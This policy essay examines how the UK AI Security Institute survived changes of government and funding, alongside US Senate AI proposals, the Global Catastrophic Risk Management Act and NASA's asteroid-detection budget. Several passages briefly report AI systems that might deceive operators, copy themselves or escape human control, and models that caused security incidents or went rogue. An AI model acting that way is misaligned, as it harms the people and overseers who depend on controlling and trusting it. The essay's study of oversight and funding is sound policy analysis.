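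The government soon shifted its emphasis towards safety. When it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair, it said the taskforce would "lead vital AI safety research" with the same £100 million, according to its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. That October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it completely. He quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and then announced the AI Safety Institute.

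Sunak tempered this warning by saying that nobody needed to be "losing sleep" over extinction and that some experts thought it would never happen. Catastrophe was a prominent reason for the institute, but there were always others. The institute would also study bias and misinformation, and Sunak said that leading the world in safe AI would bring Britain jobs and investment.

The government launched it a week later at Bletchley Park, where governments and AI companies had gathered for the first global summit on AI safety. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it was Britain's contribution to an agreement at the summit to cooperate on safety testing. The founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses the institute. It gave the mission as to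 "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Staff would test AI systems for four things:

- whether they could help people carry out cyberattacks or acquire weapons
- how they might harm society, for example through biased answers or manipulation
- how well their safeguards and security worked
- whether they might escape human control, for example by deceiving their operators or copying themselves

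The institute kept only the taskforce's safety research. The taskforce's other aims, finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening Britain's own capabilities, stayed with DSIT's policy staff. Money that ministers had justified by economic growth therefore moved toward research on severe risks, which is the opposite of dilution.

This kind of shift is probably easier in Britain than in the United States. The taskforce reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, so once Sunak became interested in safety, he could change its purpose without persuading legislators.

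### What Labour shelved and what it kept

The safety institute continued after Labour won the general election of July 2024. In August, however, the new government shelved £1.3 billion of technology projects that the Conservatives had promised less than a year earlier, as the BBC reported in *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. Of this, £800 million was for an exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, 50 times faster than any machine in Britain at the time. The other £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power.

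The cuts seem to have depended on whether funding was already in place, so they are weak evidence that a narrow safety mission outlasts general spending on AI. DSIT said that the Conservatives had promised the £1.3 billion without ever putting it in the department's budget. The Conservatives replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite* reports that another £300 million for the AI Research Resource was already in place and that ministers let it go ahead. Because the same program kept the money it had and lost the money it was still waiting for, its label can't explain the difference.

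Cost probably mattered too. The price of the Edinburgh supercomputer would fund AISI for 12 years at its 2025/26 budget, so a government looking for large savings had little to gain by closing AISI.

Labour also restored the broader spending. In June 2025, ten months after canceling the supercomputer, it promised up to £750 million for one at Edinburgh, as Times Higher Education (2025) reported. The Spending Review that month also funded a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource. The founding paper had promised AISI priority access to that resource's computers, and without them the institute would have struggled to do its tests.

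Labour's decision on AISI in the same Spending Review is better evidence of commitment than its decision to leave the institute alone in 2024. The Conservatives had promised to keep annual funding at the 2024/25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. Labour was not obliged to keep that promise, and it had just shown it was willing to break expensive ones. But it gave AISI £240 million, enough to run it until March 2030.

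That money was part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. AISI's share was 12 percent. This resembles a carve-out in a package that ministers promoted for its economic benefits, but it protects AISI less than an American carve-out written into law. DSIT's (2025) research spending plans allow it to move money between years and away from programs that disappoint.

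### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the risks the new name was meant to emphasize: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle gave the institute a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on problems such as AI-generated images of child abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's scientists.

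Kyle dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, he wrote that other DSIT projects were dealing with bias and that the change would match what the public expected of such an institute (Kyle, 2025).

The new name fit poorly with DSIT's own definitions from 2023. The founding paper had defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and tampering, and "AI safety" as preventing harm from AI in general. Under those definitions, an AI Security Institute would have been a cybersecurity office. Kyle instead used "security" to cover anything AI might do that threatens the country or helps criminals.

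Supporters described the change as a clarification. Hogarth, who had stayed on as chair, said that the institute's focus had been on security "from the start". Kyle went further, saying that its work "won't change". His claim is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which made harm to society one of the four areas for testing, with biased outputs as an example. Hogarth's is easier to accept, because an institute can focus mainly on security and still do some work on bias.

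Critics disagreed about what had gone wrong. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, thought the government was turning to military uses of AI. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) warned that the most advanced models have weaknesses that could themselves endanger national security. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the original mandate.

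eWeek's headline would suit the American renaming better, since Kyle chose a word that also describes weapons and cyberattacks. But the government did give critics some grounds for suspicion. It announced the new name together with an agreement to explore how Anthropic's AI could improve public services and help the economy grow. A different unit negotiated that agreement, but AISI tests Anthropic's models, and ministers now had another reason to stay on good terms with the company.

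Under the new remit, staff would spend less time on bias and more on fraud and abuse images, which are terrible crimes but don't threaten millions of lives. For someone mainly worried about catastrophe, the first change narrowed the remit and the second broadened it. Outsiders can't tell which change was larger because there is no public breakdown of staff time.

### What happened to work on loss of control

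The government did not include loss of control among the risks it listed on February 14, but Kyle returned to it ten days later. He told Onwurah that risks might come not only from people who misuse AI but "from the models themselves", a point he took from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A written statement to Parliament contained the same warning and added that the institute would be "critical to this mission" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025).

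Kyle put crime and weapons in the press release and loss of control in documents that few voters would read. He may have left loss of control out of the release to keep it short. But politicians can also do this deliberately, advertising the widely supported part of a program and recording the rest where specialists will find it.

The institute's grants are better evidence than ministers' statements, because ministers can mention a risk without funding research on it. Soon after the renaming, the institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects. In SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, Hogarth named human oversight of autonomous systems, along with misuse, among the subjects the fund would support.

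The Alignment Project, which AISI launched later in 2025 with other funders, is a clearer case. It pays outside researchers to work on alignment, which wins few votes. This research doesn't help catch fraudsters, and its benefits may appear only if much more powerful systems are built, if at all. A government that cared about "security" only in the sense of crime and terrorism would have had little reason to fund it. That private funders joined also suggests that public money doesn't always drive private donors away.

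On its website, the AI Security Institute reports more than £15 million in grant funding for research into solutions. This equals nearly a quarter of its 2025/26 budget, although grants can last several years and not all concern loss of control. The institute says it tests leading models before release, informs governments about new capabilities, and finds ways to reduce the risks. All of this work can also address dangers that don't depend on criminal misuse.

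Legislators also still expected the institute to work on the problem. In March 2026, a year after Kyle changed its name, an MP described the institute's research in a parliamentary question as covering AI's ability to evade human control and models' tendency to take "misaligned actions" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The clearest evidence came that November, when the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister since July. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute told him that AI companies had come "a lot closer" to systems that improve themselves without human involvement. It believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also said that present safety techniques had serious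 limits and that it knew of no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham read the main conclusion to a parliamentary committee, and his office published the letter the day after it was dated. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he made it a core principle that humans must always keep control of AI. He also said he didn't wish to be alarmist, much as Sunak had three years before. Meanwhile, the US administration had reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

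### The budget by year

British financial years begin in April, and DSIT's October 2025 figures cover 2025/26 onward. In 2023 the government announced a single sum for the taskforce rather than an annual budget, and it announced another single sum in the October 2026 Budget.

| Financial year | Funding |
|---|---|
| 2023/24 and 2024/25 | Annual figures not available (£100 million announced for the taskforce in April 2023) |
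| 2025/26 | £66 million |
| 2026/27 | £60 million |
| 2027/28 | £60 million |
| 2028/29 | £60 million |
| 2029/30 | £60 million |
| Added in the October 2026 Budget | £120 million, timetable not given |

The Spending Review continued AISI's funding but did not provide for growth. DSIT described the £60 million a year as enough "to maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about 16 percent less than £66 million did in 2025/26. Over the same period, DSIT planned to raise the annual budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious science of many kinds, from £184 million to £400 million. In 2025, then, ministers wanted to keep AISI but were more eager to expand a funder with a much broader purpose.

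A year later, in October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million. If the institute spends all of it by March 2030, its funding for the four years will rise by half, from £240 million to £360 million, or an average of £90 million a year.

The Treasury made a broad case, arguing that Britain would enjoy the economic benefits of AI only if businesses and public services could withstand cyberattacks, biological threats and other dangers. AISI would test new systems and develop technical standards. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had been blunter less than two weeks earlier, saying he would not accept a future in which Britain depended on technologies it "cannot understand or control", according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*.

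This argument had become easier to make after models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused security incidents during testing. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connected the announcement to the growing concern that followed. Similarly, California's voters had approved money for flood control after Hurricane Katrina. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported that the Budget also included £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. This is about as close as a government has come to giving loss of control its own budget line, though the unit will respond to incidents and may do little to prevent them.

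techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counted at least £415 million for AI security, including £165 million for defenses against biological threats. AISI's £120 million was about 29 percent of that total. Much of the rest was for cyber defense, so a budget headline about "AI security" would overstate the spending on research into AI's own dangers.

### How AISI compares with CAISI

Transformer's claim that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding is roughly right, but the ratio depends on which budgets one compares. The table converts pounds to dollars at about $1.34 per pound, the October 2026 rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News.

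| AISI | CAISI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million ($89 million), 2025/26 | $15 million, including half of a two-year loan | 5.9 |
| £60 million ($81 million), 2026/27 | $15 million, including half of a two-year loan | 5.4 |
| £60 million ($81 million), 2026/27 | $10 million, from Congress alone | 8 |

The 5.4 figure better matches July 2026, when Transformer published its comparison, because Britain's 2026/27 financial year had already started. The higher figure fits the American fiscal year about equally well, because that year began in October 2025, halfway through Britain's 2025/26 financial year. If CAISI's temporary loan is excluded, AISI's advantage is larger than Transformer reported.

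The October money may widen the gap. At an average of £90 million a year, AISI would have about $121 million. CAISI would have $28 million, less than a quarter as much, if Congress granted the White House's full request. If Congress approved the House committee's $15 million instead, AISI would have about eight times as much as CAISI. The American economy is also several times larger than Britain's, so the gap is even wider relative to national income.

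These figures measure budgets, not testing capacity. AISI gives some of its money to outside researchers, so its budget overstates its advantage in testing. But the budget may also leave out AISI's priority access to public supercomputers, which may be worth a lot.

The staff comparison is harder to check. Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times as many people as CAISI, but NIST's official figure, the equivalent of 67 full-time staff in 2025, covers its whole AI program, not just CAISI. If Transformer's ratios are both right, AISI also had more money per employee, perhaps because of its grants and computing costs.

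### Why the institute survived

Britain's budget process explains a good deal of AISI's survival, though advocates could credit the institute's narrow mission. Ministers could fund AISI for four years at once, and when AI models began breaking into real companies in the summer of 2026, ministers announced more money within about three months. CAISI had received no extra appropriation by early December. But ministers used the same power to cancel the Edinburgh supercomputer, so their control of the budget explains how they could protect AISI more than why they wanted to.

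Support from the prime minister's office explains AISI's creation and recent growth better than it explains the institute's survival in 2024. Sunak's support might have harmed the institute once he lost, as President Biden's support seems to have harmed the word "safety" in Washington, but Labour kept the institute. Its connection to the prime minister's office became close again under Burnham. In September 2026, he and the Cabinet Office announced Jade Leung's appointment as AISI's vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). Transformer had already described her as AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. The extra £120 million followed a month after the announcement.

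AISI's technical staff may better explain why it survived the change of government. Labour inherited a working team of specialists who could easily earn more at AI companies, and it would have had trouble assembling another if it had closed the institute. Hogarth stayed on as chair, which made it easier to keep the team together. Under this explanation, the new ministers only had to think that they would sometimes need people who understood advanced AI, whatever they believed about extinction.

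Useful results probably came too late to decide the question in 2024, when the institute was eight months old, but they are more relevant to the 2026 increase. By then, AISI had found vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged, and Transformer reported that the institute was contributing to regulation and working with the National Cyber Security Centre, though it had no regulatory powers.

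In a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's testing before release had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than three million sexualized images. AISI could not have stopped it, because its founding paper had ruled out any responsibility for decisions about releasing models. Dodds's complaint was really about the lack of a regulator, but a testing institute can lose support if the public expects it to prevent whatever it tests for.

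The institute's lack of power may even have helped it by making it acceptable to industry. Companies have less reason to oppose an institute that finds flaws in their products if it can't keep those products off the market. The technology trade body techUK had asked for more AISI funding before the 2026 Budget and welcomed the result. In the announcement of the institute's new name, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep working with it.

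No party in Parliament had an obvious reason to oppose AISI, either. The Conservatives had founded it, so they could hardly attack Labour for keeping it, and Labour could present it as part of national security. Neither party had to stop talking about severe risks to support the institute, which counts against the claim that only a broad label can win support from both sides. But both parties also promised growth, and no British government has tried to justify the institute's funding by the risk of catastrophe alone.

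The same freedom that let ministers protect AISI also lets them change its aim. Kyle removed bias from the institute's remit with a speech and a press release, and a future minister could remove loss of control the same way.

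## Two proposals that won support but little money

British ministers could give AISI £240 million without the opposition's agreement. In Congress, advocates usually start by looking for sponsors from both parties, but two proposals show how little money bipartisan support can bring. The first was a broad Senate plan for AI that touched on computer chips, fentanyl and local newspapers, and the second became a law about threats to human civilization.

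### The Senate's AI roadmap

In May 2024, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a plan called "Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence". The group had two Democrats (Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and Martin Heinrich) and two Republicans (Mike Rounds and Todd Young). The previous autumn, it had held nine forums with more than 150 experts, including chief executives, union leaders and civil rights advocates.

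The plan gives more attention to research than to any other subject, according to *Bipartisan Group of Senators Release Legislative Roadmap Report on Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) from the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents computer scientists. The senators' first recommendation was that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense, "as soon as possible". Rounds said the spending would repay taxpayers over the long term and pointed to Chinese spending, according to Insurance Journal's *US Senators Unveil AI Policy Roadmap, Seek Government Funding Boost* (2024).

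The senators listed twelve priorities for the money, which offered something to many different groups:

- universities and national laboratories would get research grants, shared computing power and prizes for ambitious projects
- chipmakers would get help with designing and manufacturing advanced chips
- manufacturers would get research on robotics and new materials
- local election offices would get money for cybersecurity
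- federal agencies would get modern software, including better tools for enforcing export controls
- NIST would get money for testing AI, for the US AI Safety Institute and for overdue building repairs

Another twelve priorities covered defense. The rest of the roadmap addressed small businesses, displaced workers, musicians and writers, hospital patients, and parents worried about what their children see online.

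The US AI Safety Institute appeared in one of the twelve non-defense priorities, alongside NIST's building repairs. The list's only other use of the word "safety" concerned workplaces. The first priority included research on "trustworthy AI", but its examples were transparency, explainability, privacy, interoperability and security. The $32 billion target didn't cover assessing whether AI could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because the senators put that work in the defense list.

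They mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" in their introduction, asked committees to study the likelihood and dangers of artificial general intelligence, and wanted legislation to promote research on AI's risks. But they did not say how much money any of this should get.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries about extinction from AI, went through the plan line by line in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*. He noted that existential risk had taken up at most part of the last two forums, and that most of the $32 billion could plausibly go to semiconductors. Although the plan was mostly about building more advanced AI, he thought its spending proposals were rather good, partly because NIST's safety work badly needed money.

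### Why four senators could not deliver the money

The Washington Times (2024) reported that the roadmap proposed no specific legislation and was meant to guide the Senate's committees. Schumer said at the press conference that anything the Senate achieved would be "done by the committees". The working group also announced a sum before it had an agreement with the House. According to FedScoop, Schumer still had to approach the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and planned to meet him soon.

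The senators also avoided the hardest part of budgeting, dividing the money. They gave no figure for any of the twelve priorities and said only that chip research should be funded "as needed". A chipmaker and a safety researcher could both welcome the plan because neither knew what share the other would get. Congress could have met the senators' $32 billion target without giving the US AI Safety Institute any more money.

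They didn't propose cuts to pay for it either. They asked for emergency appropriations, which don't count toward the spending caps Congress had set for that year. This made the plan easier to endorse because no program would have to shrink, but appropriators would have to defend a very large addition to federal borrowing. Mowshowitz thought economic growth would repay the money, but appropriators couldn't use future growth to fund the plan.

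The senators also had little time. The $32 billion figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had suggested doubling spending each year, from $8 billion in fiscal 2024 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. The senators published their plan with less than five months of fiscal 2024 left and an election approaching. *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024), by the law firm Mintz, judged that comprehensive AI legislation was still unlikely in that Congress. A continuing resolution then funded NIST and NSF for fiscal 2025, and Schumer stopped being majority leader in January 2025.

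Congress does not appear to have passed the emergency appropriation. Twenty months after the roadmap, it finally enacted a regular bill for the science agencies, which set aside a total of about $85 million for AI at NIST and the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, or 0.3 percent of the $32 billion target. That total excludes the AI research that NSF and other agencies fund from their general budgets. But NSF's whole budget that year, for all fields of science, was only $8.75 billion, so Congress is very unlikely to have come near the target.

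### A law about human extinction

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act began with a much more alarming subject. Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced it in June 2022. An article in Breaking Defense supporting the bill argued that federal agencies handled pandemics, nuclear weapons and new technologies separately, and that nobody had ever assessed the dangers together.

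The committee Peters chaired approved the bill by voice vote that August, so there is no record of how each senator voted. The committee's report, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), openly discussed human extinction and named AI as one possible cause of catastrophe. It included a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the bill would cause no direct spending. The office did not estimate how much agencies would need from future appropriations to carry out the bill.

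The bill reached the Senate's calendar on December 13, 2022, but never got its own vote in the full Senate, according to LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). By then, its supporters had put a revised version into the annual defense authorization act, which became law on December 23. Most members who voted for that act were surely thinking about the armed forces.

The U.S. Code now defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". The Act gave the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) four main tasks:

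1. assess global catastrophic risk with the help of more than a dozen other departments and agencies
2. report to Congress within a year, and every ten years after that, on the likelihood and consequences of such disasters over the next 30 years
3. add a strategy to federal emergency plans for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe
4. test the strategy in a national exercise and report the results to Congress

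The strategy had to assume that power, water, hospitals and communications might all have failed, that state governments might barely function, and that the military might be too busy fighting to help.

The Act's requirements are weaker than they look. Officials must hold the exercise within a year of adding the strategy to the emergency plans, but the Act sets no deadline for adding it, so they could delay both indefinitely. The Act provides no money and gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the required assessments and reports.

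The committee's version would also have required the president to set up an interagency committee on catastrophic risk within 90 days, but Congress left this out of the final law. Such a committee might have achieved little, but its members could have asked for staff and a budget. The law instead gave the work to two officials who were already responsible for hurricanes, borders and terrorism.

### What RAND's assessment delivered

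The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA gave the assessment to a research center that the nonprofit RAND runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examined six threats. The department chose AI as one of the six, although the Act had referred only to "emerging technologies".

The summary gives the following estimates:

| Threat | Likelihood | Expected change over the next decade |
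|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Steady or falling |
| Supervolcano eruption | Once in about 15,000 years | Steady or falling |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80 percent this century | Rising |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Under 1 percent | Rising |
| Severe pandemic | No figure | Rising |
| AI catastrophe | No figure ("deeply uncertain") | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

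Over the Act's 30-year period, these rates imply a chance of about 0.2 percent for a supervolcano eruption and about three in a million for the large asteroid. No such calculation is possible for an AI catastrophe. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about its likelihood or consequences and little rigorous modeling.

The assessment did not focus on probabilities, although Congress had asked for expert estimates of the combined risk. That choice was defensible, since an invented number for AI might have done more harm than giving none. But it made the assessment less useful for winning money. Advocates of flood control can cite Healy and Malhotra's estimate of the damage that preparedness prevents, but the assessment contained no comparable estimate for AI.

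It did call for a larger "federally funded research agenda" to reduce the uncertainty, but it addressed this recommendation to "the United States and other countries", not to a particular agency, and its summary proposed no budget. It suggested ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, from better-designed systems to a pause in development. Under response and recovery, it listed stockpiles for nuclear war and medical treatments for pandemics, but marked AI "not applicable" because the possible outcomes were too uncertain.

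RAND announced the assessment on October 31, 2024, in the newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024) also dates its publication to about then and attributes it to the department. The law required a report by December 23, 2023. If the assessment was that report, it was about ten months late.

### Whether anything else followed

The department must have paid RAND something, presumably from its existing budget, but the Act doesn't seem to have led to any new program or appropriation.

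OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* suggests why, drawing on interviews with one official from the department and one from FEMA in the autumn of 2024, nearly two years after the Act passed. The department still had no office that assessed risks across all of homeland security. An official said the department lacked reliable ways to turn risk assessments into "priorities, policies, and budgets". The official added that leaders might not want responsibility for a new risk without extra resources, because they could be blamed if things went wrong. The Act created this problem by adding duties without money.

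The OECD researchers did not discuss the Act and finished their interviews just before the assessment came out, so their study can't show what officials did with the assessment. But the study describes a department that was poorly placed to turn a report into a budget request. The Act had also lost its main Republican supporter when Portman left the Senate in January 2023, 11 days after it became law.

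The Act passes only one of the three tests of survival, the test of aim, and it does so in its wording but not in practice. The department must still report every ten years, so the next report is due by December 2033. A ten-year interval may be short enough for supervolcanoes, but it is far too long for AI.

### Endorsement and money

The roadmap shows that breadth isn't enough to secure money, but not that breadth hurts. The senators asked for $32 billion, which was 3,200 times what the US AI Safety Institute received from Congress that year. A narrow proposal for that amount would surely have failed too, and a broad one for $100 million might have passed.

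The Act shows that Congress will pass a law that mentions human extinction. But because it included no request for money, it never competed with other programs for funding, and its supporters never had to defend it in a separate vote. It is therefore weak evidence that appropriators would fund a program framed around catastrophe.

The Act was also broad. A senator could support it because of pandemics, nuclear war or asteroids without having any view on AI. Its strategy called for "personal and local readiness" and less reliance on government relief, which many conservatives would like. As with German childcare, supporters could want the same thing for different reasons, although here what they wanted was mostly a set of documents.

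Each proposal lacked something an appropriation needs. The roadmap named a sum but didn't say how to divide it, and the Act assigned duties to particular officials but no money to carry them out. These omissions made both proposals easier to support, because no supporter had to accept less money for something else. To judge how much a sponsor's support is worth, an advocate could ask which account the money would come from and whether the sponsor would defend the request against other claims on that account.

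### Did the roadmap prepare the ground?

A defender of the roadmap could argue that the senators never meant the $32 billion target literally and were trying to make smaller sums seem reasonable. Congress did later fund the pilot of the research resource, which the roadmap had supported, and it rejected most of the White House's proposed cuts to the science agencies. Young and Heinrich kept working on AI bills, and Rounds became an appropriator. The forums may also have taught many senators and their staff about AI, with effects that wouldn't appear in any budget.

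The timing makes this hard to accept in full. The bill to establish the research resource already existed when the four senators endorsed it. The US AI Safety Institute also already had its appropriation, which was no larger two years later. Congress also protected science in general in 2026, including much research unrelated to AI. The roadmap may still have helped to prevent cuts.

Comparing the programs on the senators' list with similar AI programs they left out would test the argument. If the listed programs gained more in later appropriations, after allowing for how well each was doing before May 2024, the roadmap would deserve some credit. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

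The Act can be defended in the same way. Advocates can now cite a government-commissioned assessment that treats AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe and recommends more federal research. But an appropriator who reads it will also learn how thin the evidence on AI is, and could take that as a reason either to fund the research or to wait.

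## Asteroid detection at NASA

Congress had assigned duties without funding them long before the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. In 2005, it ordered NASA to search for dangerous asteroids but provided no extra money for the search. The program's budget later rose from less than $4 million a year to almost $300 million in fiscal 2024, while its main public justification remained that an asteroid could kill a great many people.

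### Two targets

NASA calls this work planetary defense. It consists mostly of finding near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets that come within 30 million miles of Earth's orbit. In 1998, after years of prompting from Congress, NASA set out to find 90 percent of those at least a kilometer wide, whose impact could cause a global disaster. It has since met that goal, but a 2005 law set a harder one of finding 90 percent of the objects at least 140 meters wide by 2020.

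Most asteroids covered by the second goal would not threaten civilization. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) gives the example of 2020 LD, an asteroid between 50 and 200 meters wide that astronomers discovered only after it had passed Earth. An impact would have released the energy of 200 megatons of TNT and leveled buildings more than 20 kilometers away. With the second goal, Congress had moved its focus from a threat to the whole world toward smaller but more frequent disasters.

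Both goals are percentages, so NASA has to estimate how many objects exist, including those nobody has seen. Astronomers do this by surveying part of the sky and extrapolating from what they find. By these estimates, NASA had found 24 percent of the objects larger than 140 meters by September 2014 and about 45 percent by April 2025. That was half the 90 percent goal, five years after the deadline. At the same pace, about two percentage points a year, NASA would reach the goal around 2048.

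### How the money arrived

The 2005 law was an authorization, and for five years almost no appropriations followed. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, calculated that the search received about 0.02 percent of NASA's spending in those years, less than headquarters staff spent on travel. (Dreier works for the Planetary Society, which campaigns for planetary defense.)

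The table combines his figures for 2009 to 2019 with later ones from the inspector general and from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). The last column uses the US consumer price index to convert the amounts to 2024 dollars.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Received ($ million) | Received, in 2024 dollars ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 8 |
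| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | 11 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 28 |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 28 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 54 |
| 2015 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 53 |
| 2016 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 65 |
| 2017 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 77 |
| 2018 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 95 |
| 2019 | 150.0 | 157.0 | 193 |
| 2020 to 2022 | Not available | Not available | Not available |
| 2023 | Not available | 135.5 | 139 |
| 2024 | Not available | 296.7 | 297 |
| 2025 | Not available | Not available | Not available |
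| 2026 | 304.2 | Not available (300.0 for one telescope) | Not available |
| 2027 | Not available | None enacted by December 3, 2026 | Not available |

From 2009 to 2024, the budget grew about 80-fold, or 55-fold after inflation. The 2025 figure is missing partly because the White House's 2027 request, unlike earlier ones, left out NASA's actual spending for the last completed year, as The Planetary Society's *Missing funding data* points out.

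The case for looking for asteroids was no stronger in 2010 than in 2005, so Dreier looked for a political explanation and found one in NASA's plans for astronauts. In its request for fiscal 2011, the White House canceled a program to return people to the Moon and proposed other destinations, including asteroids. It also asked for five times as much money to find asteroids, partly because astronauts might visit some of them. The 2014 request doubled the search budget. That year, NASA wanted to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon and first had to find a suitable one.

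A National Research Council report in early 2010 had also made the scientific case for more funding, so the astronauts may not be the only reason the budget grew. But they gave NASA a second reason to fund the search without changing what the money bought, much as economic worries helped supporters of German childcare. NASA never carried out the plan to move an asteroid, but the search kept its larger budget.

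### What Chelyabinsk changed

On February 15, 2013, a meteor 18 meters wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of 30 atomic bombs. The blast damaged buildings and injured more than 1,000 people. The budget of NASA's asteroid detection program doubled the next fiscal year, but the timing alone does not prove that the explosion persuaded Congress to increase it.

According to Dreier, the White House had already settled on the $40 million request when the Chelyabinsk meteor arrived, so the meteor did not prompt it. CAISI's large budget request likewise came months before the Hugging Face break-in. Chelyabinsk may have made it easier for Congress to approve the full amount, but funding stayed at about $40 million for another year and didn't double again until 2019. The meteor was also far too small to count toward the 140-meter target.

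The Planetary Society's presentation *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years* concludes that "external events drive policy" while "internal events drive funding". The claim about policy fits what followed the Chelyabinsk explosion reasonably well. The inspector general audited the program in 2014 and found a single executive managing a loose collection of research projects. NASA officials used that audit to justify creating the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. How much the explosion contributed is hard to judge, since auditors could have found the same problems without it.

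### A test and a telescope

The next large increases came from building spacecraft. The Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) was a plan to crash a spacecraft into an asteroid and see how much this changed the asteroid's path. Congress began paying for it in fiscal 2017, two years before NASA formally proposed it. Dreier thinks this eagerness had much to do with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed the project. The laboratory was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission of its own to work on next. DART accounted for $98 million of the $157 million that the program received in 2019.

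In September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and altered its orbit. The impact was the first demonstration that people could deflect an asteroid.

Until fiscal 2018, NASA's budget listed the program as "Near-Earth Object Observations", a small part of planetary research. NASA then gave it a more dramatic name, "Planetary Defense", and its own budget line alongside the Mars program. The new name drew attention to the potential disaster, whereas officials removed the word "safety" when they renamed the US AI Safety Institute. The name probably mattered less than the DART spacecraft, which accounted for most of the new money, but it evidently didn't scare appropriators away.

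DART could deflect an asteroid only after somebody had found it. NASA's main tool for finding asteroids is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect the heat of those too dark to see easily in visible light. It will also find some that telescopes on the ground miss because of the Sun's glare. NASA requires it to find two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids larger than 140 meters within five years, and hopes it will find 90 percent within twelve.

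The history of the NEO Surveyor telescope shows how a program can lose money even without opponents. The project began with a design study in 2016, but NASA's planetary defense office struggled to fund it. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*, a consultant to the program credits a 2019 National Academies study and the support of NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, with moving it forward. NASA then withheld the money the project requested for fiscal 2021. Congress provided $142 million the following year, but NASA kept the project from spending most of it, according to *ASD Funding for NEO Surveyor*, a briefing from the Alliance for Space Development, which lobbied for the telescope.

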